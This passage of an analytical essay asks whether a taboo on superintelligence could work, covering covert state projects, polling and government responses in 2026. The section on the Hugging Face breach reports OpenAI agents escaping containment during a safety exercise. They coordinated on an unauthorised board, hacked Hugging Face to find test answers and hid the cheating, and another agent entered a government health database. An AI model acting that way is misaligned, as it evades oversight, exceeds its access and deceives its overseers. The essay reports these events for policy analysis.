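The scenario's covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million, of which roughly half are used for AI research. The open projects together therefore have about 200 times as much computing power for research. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes research about three times faster. At that rate, the covert project would need about 12 years to match one year of open research.

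Neither reassurance would hold under a taboo without inspectors. Nobody would count the chips, so a government might divert five million, ten times as many, by disguising the work as commercial computing. Its project would then, by the same rule, be only about four times slower than the open frontier had been. And if the taboo had worked, even a slow project would eventually overtake rivals that had stopped.

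In an online discussion of a full shutdown, one of the people behind Plan A conceded that a covert project with 100,000 chips would give a state little strategic advantage while everyone else was advancing, but that in a world that had dismantled its chip industry, such a project might by 2040 be only a few years from fully automating AI research. The team is not confident about any of these figures. *Additional research for Plan A*, the team's published list of open questions, says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

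### Secrecy without stigma

Some people want governments to develop superintelligence in secret even though the work is legal and, in many places, admired. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) considers how the United States could run a secured national project. The report, from the security consultancy Gladstone AI, draws on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and researchers at the leading companies.

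Harris and Harris want secrecy because they fear spying and sabotage, not because of shame. They think China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, so the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's progress than the American government does. Chinese factories also make important data-centre components, which could contain hidden means of spying or sabotage. Harris and Harris therefore want a new, heavily guarded data centre and an intelligence operation to disrupt rival projects. They also worry that nobody may be able to control superintelligence, and that it could give too much power to whoever commands it.

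Companies also keep some AI models secret, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that policymakers and outside auditors can't see the dangers these unreleased models may pose. The AI Futures Project expects companies to hide their most capable systems for longer as AI speeds up their own research, because they will fear helping competitors, provoking a public backlash and getting shut down. A taboo would strengthen the fears of backlash and shutdown, so it might make companies more secretive before it made them stop.

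If governments would take over frontier AI anyway to protect it from spies, the alternative to a taboo is a race between two guarded national projects, rather than the open companies, watched by journalists and customers, that the displacement argument assumes. Such a race could also lead each side to assume the worst about the other, since a Chinese analyst, for example, would have no way to see inside a new American data centre.

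A legal secret project can still have overseers. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts, authorized by Congress to approve or reject decisions such as training a new model. Staff could call an emergency pause, and anyone with a safety objection could have a representative argue it anonymously. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying an American intelligence system set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

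The managers of a project that violated a taboo could hardly ask Congress to create a board to oversee it. If superintelligence were also illegal at home, anyone who learned of the project would have a crime to report, so the managers would tell as few people as possible. The Soviet government limited knowledge of its germ weapons in this way, classifying them more highly than nuclear ones. A taboo may therefore do less to create secret projects than to deprive them of the oversight that a legal secret project could have.

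### Slower and safer, or unseen and more dangerous

Supporters of a ban think it would be worthwhile even if some secret work continued. *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, predicts that research would slow down a lot once it was illegal, though a few people might set up an underground network to share results. A government project would have more resources than such a network, but it would have fewer researchers and chips than today's industry and no competitors releasing a new model every few months, so everyone else would have longer to learn of it and respond.

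The opposite view is that a secret project would be left with the least trustworthy people to run it. People with doubts would have refused to join, outside scientists could not check its methods, and its managers would have strong reasons to hide an accident. When anthrax leaked from a secret Soviet weapons facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979, doctors had to treat patients while officials concealed the source. If a superintelligent system escaped, there might be no time to investigate.

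The two views disagree partly about how likely a secret project is to succeed. Suppose an open race would certainly produce superintelligence within ten years, with a 40% chance of catastrophe, while a successful secret project would carry a 60% chance. The taboo would reduce the danger if the chance that anyone succeeds in secret within those ten years is below two in three. If both rivals run secret projects with equal and independent chances of success, each project's chance would have to be below about 42% for the taboo to reduce the danger. These figures cover only the risk of catastrophe, and a secret project that stayed under control could still give one government power over everyone else.

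Evidence about how much computing superintelligence requires would help to decide between the two views. If it takes tens of millions of chips and years of large experiments, a secret project will probably be slow and fairly easy to find. If better algorithms make 10,000 chips in an ordinary data centre enough, the project will probably be quick and hard to find. The computing needed to train a given model has fallen rapidly, which points towards the second possibility, though nobody yet knows how much superintelligence would need.

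Evidence about how secret institutions behave would matter as much. The case for tolerating some secret work would be stronger if classified AI projects reported accidents to outside overseers and stopped when their own staff raised an alarm. It would be weaker if a government hid an accident, or if its legislature learned of a project only from a defector.

Detection would also have to lead to action. Supporters of a ban say states could use limited force against a government that broke it, and the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025. But international inspectors had been visiting Iran's main enrichment sites for years, so the United States knew where they were. Attacking a nuclear-armed rival's data centre on the word of one defector would be far more dangerous.

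## Whether a stigma is forming

A government has to hide a superintelligence project from its own scientists and voters only if they would condemn it. Many people are clearly worried about AI, but people can worry about an activity without stigmatising it. People who worry about climate change, for example, still book flights and tell their friends about the holiday. Stigma affects what people are willing to be seen doing, so the best evidence for it is behaviour that makes somebody lose money, work or standing.

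| | If the work carried a stigma | If people were only worried |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Turn the jobs down or keep quiet about them | Take the jobs and sign petitions |
| Investors | Sell their shares | Buy shares and ask about the risks |
| Governments | Deny that they are building it | Promise to build it safely |
| Developers | Hide the work or make excuses for it | Announce it, with warnings |

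### What Americans tell pollsters

The Future of Life Institute released a national poll with the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. In the press release, Hardin reports that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't show that, because the 95% could include people with no opinion and people who would accept a race under stricter rules. The release gives no sample size and only paraphrases the questions. As paraphrased, the first question invites agreement, since few people would want a company to build something before anyone knew how to control it.

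Pollsters who aren't campaigning on the issue have since found similar unease. In a September survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, eight in ten American adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. The match between this 64% and the institute's figure is a coincidence, since someone who wants slower progress may not want a prohibition. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes another September poll, in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

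People who fear AI may blame someone other than its developers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But Brian O'Neill, an associate dean of computing at Quinnipiac, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Someone with that worry would probably condemn a criminal who used a chatbot before condemning the engineer who trained it.

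*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The finding comes from a study, apparently by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, that asked the question closest to the campaigners' demand. Most Americans also oppose more data centres, according to a poll by ABC, the Washington Post and Ipsos (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). This opposition could deprive developers of sites, as Miller hopes landlords will, but it may come from concern about electricity bills rather than stigma against AI. A better test of stigma would be to ask parents whether they would be ashamed if their child took a job building superintelligence.

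The party split that one of Miller's critics feared has not appeared so far. Ortutay and Sanders found concern about the speed of development in both parties, and few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI. Slightly fewer than half considered competition with China highly important, although Trump cites it as a reason not to slow down.

### Employees, companies and investors

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report warning that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a critical account from Shanghai, describes the company's evidence. By May, Anthropic's AI, Claude, was writing over 80% of the code the company added to its internal software, up from less than 10% before early 2025. Engineers were adding about eight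 times as much code each quarter as they had in 2024.

Anthropic urged the leading laboratories to slow down or pause together. It said a laboratory that stopped alone would achieve much less, because its competitors would carry on. A pause would therefore need to include well-resourced laboratories in several countries, each able to verify that the others had stopped. Five days later, Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

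This was an offer of reciprocity, whereas a company that found the work disgraceful would have reason to stop even if its competitors didn't. Still, companies don't usually explain why they keep making their main product, so the explanation is a faint sign that Anthropic thinks the work needs defending. This is much weaker evidence of a stigma than the denials over gas in Syria, because Anthropic published figures on how fast it was progressing.

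Calling for a slowdown has become more respectable among developers. OpenAI's Sam Altman had earlier described Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". But when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked companies on 12 September to improve their models more slowly, Altman and Elon Musk both said they agreed, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). These statements did not require any of the three to give anything up.

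Anthropic did make a costly refusal earlier in the year, when the Department of Defense wanted to remove contract terms that barred it from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February, Trump told federal agencies to suspend their use of Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary declared the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic said could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. Risking billions for a principle goes further than worrying, although Fudan University treats the dispute as part of the company's effort to build a brand around safety. But the principle concerns how models are used, and Anthropic went on developing stronger ones. In May, eight other technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, agreed to supply AI for the department's classified networks.

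Some employees have gone further than their employers. Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names two who endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and objects to "playing such games". Google DeepMind's Swante Scholz, a software engineer, considers an existential catastrophe the likeliest result if development continues as it is. (He stressed that he was not speaking for his employer.)

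Both still worked for companies whose most ambitious projects the bill would ban. Miller expects stigma to drive people like them out of the industry, but they could do more to support a taboo by staying. Both would probably speak up about a forbidden project, and colleagues with doubts now know who to approach. But a security service staffing a secret laboratory would also know who they are and would exclude them.

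Miller also expected investors to shun the industry, but so far they have done the opposite. In May 2026 investors put $65 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion. On 19 November Anthropic sold shares to the public in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. It ended the first day worth about $1.75 trillion. Its value had risen about 80% in six months, during which a senator proposed prison terms for people who develop superintelligence and dozens of governments discussed the danger of losing control of AI.

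Investors may have been thinking of Anthropic's business customers, not superintelligence, when they bought the shares. But Miller predicted that disgust would spread from the dangerous work to everything else a company does, and the share price shows no sign of that. Fudan University suggests that a reputation for safety raises Anthropic's value. If so, public fear of AI can benefit a developer that seems more careful than its competitors.

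### The breach of Hugging Face

Opinion and share prices usually change slowly, but a shock can speed up the growth of a norm. The closest thing to such a shock so far came in July 2026, when more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their containment environment during a safety exercise. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) says they coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for answers to the assignment OpenAI had set them. Axios reports that the agents acknowledged in messages to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, and tried to hide the cheating.

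Politicians soon used the breach as an argument. Sanders cited it when announcing the bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September. A United Nations scientific panel published a study of the breach as world leaders gathered in New York. The panel warned of what *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) calls a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics.

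### What governments did in September 2026

Albanese had already signed an appeal that the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. Campaigners reported that 22 countries had adopted it, but the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 leaders, who represent the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. By 25 September, the number of countries had risen to 26, still without the United States or China (Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026)).

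The leaders declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, governments to share reports of serious incidents, and the United Nations to consider an institution that could set standards and enable verification. They did not mention superintelligence or ask anyone to stop developing it. Their approach resembles aviation safety regulation more than the ban on gas. It also relies on outside checks, so these governments are not proposing restraint without inspection.

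Campaigners wanted more. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) called for an immediate halt to AI systems that improve themselves and for criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, spoke more forcefully about AI weapons than about AI development. In his farewell address on 22 September, he told world leaders that "killer robots must have no place in our future". For frontier AI he asked for "responsible pacing" and additional safeguards, accepting that development would continue. If a taboo were forming, development's most prominent critic at the United Nations would probably have spoken as strongly about it as he did about weapons.

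Trump spoke less than an hour later and rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared people who fear AI to people who, he said, had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) quotes him as refusing to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI must not drift towards global governance. Trump boasted about his government's ambitions, which a government that felt any stigma would have played down.

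China's government sounded more cautious but did not support a prohibition either. After Amodei's call for a slowdown, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. A day later, in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said China gave equal weight to development and security and wanted stronger safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control". He also pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework, released that week.

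China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that humans must always keep the final decision in military uses of AI. He also defended every country's right to choose its own AI technology, criticised exclusive blocs and encouraged open-source development, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Open-source development would be hard to combine with a ban, because anyone can copy an open model. In late November Fu was still calling for responsible use, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

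After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the US and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack, but it gives neither side a way to check what the other is building.

Governments came closest to a shared norm on keeping AI under human control. The leaders who signed the appeal demanded human control, most Americans want it, and Xi said during his visit that AI must develop under it, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). This gives some support for a taboo against deliberately removing human oversight from AI research, which is narrower than a taboo on superintelligence. Each government would still judge for itself whether its own laboratories had kept enough control.

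### Whether the breach was the right kind of shock

The effect of the breach is hard to separate from everything else that happened that summer. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate, up from five speeches four years earlier, but executives and employees of AI companies had also been warning about the technology for months. The newer polls asked different questions from the Future of Life Institute's in 2025, but a pollster could measure the effect on opinion by repeating the 2025 questions word for word.

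The breach, a break-in at a software company, may alarm specialists, but it is also less likely to horrify people than the events that helped stigmatize chemical and nuclear weapons. Gas killed tens of thousands of people in the First World War and injured many more, and Hiroshima showed everyone what a nuclear bomb does to a city.

The cloned sheep of 1997 is a more hopeful precedent, because it harmed no one and still led dozens of countries to outlaw human cloning. But people could easily imagine the next step, a cloned baby, and few wanted it to happen. The next step after the Hugging Face incident is less obvious. Although the agents had escaped during a test, many governments responded by asking for more testing.

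After He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, other scientists condemned him and a court sent him to prison. By contrast, OpenAI released its next major model, Astra, on the same day that Sanders cited the breach. Less than three weeks later, Altman briefed the Security Council on AI safety, alongside Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. The Council would hardly have consulted Altman as an expert if his company's work were already considered disgraceful.

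About five months is too short to rule out a lasting effect from the breach, because a norm can take much longer to form. The Geneva Protocol came ten years after the chlorine attack near Ypres. But the companies that campaigners want to stop hope to build superintelligence within a decade.
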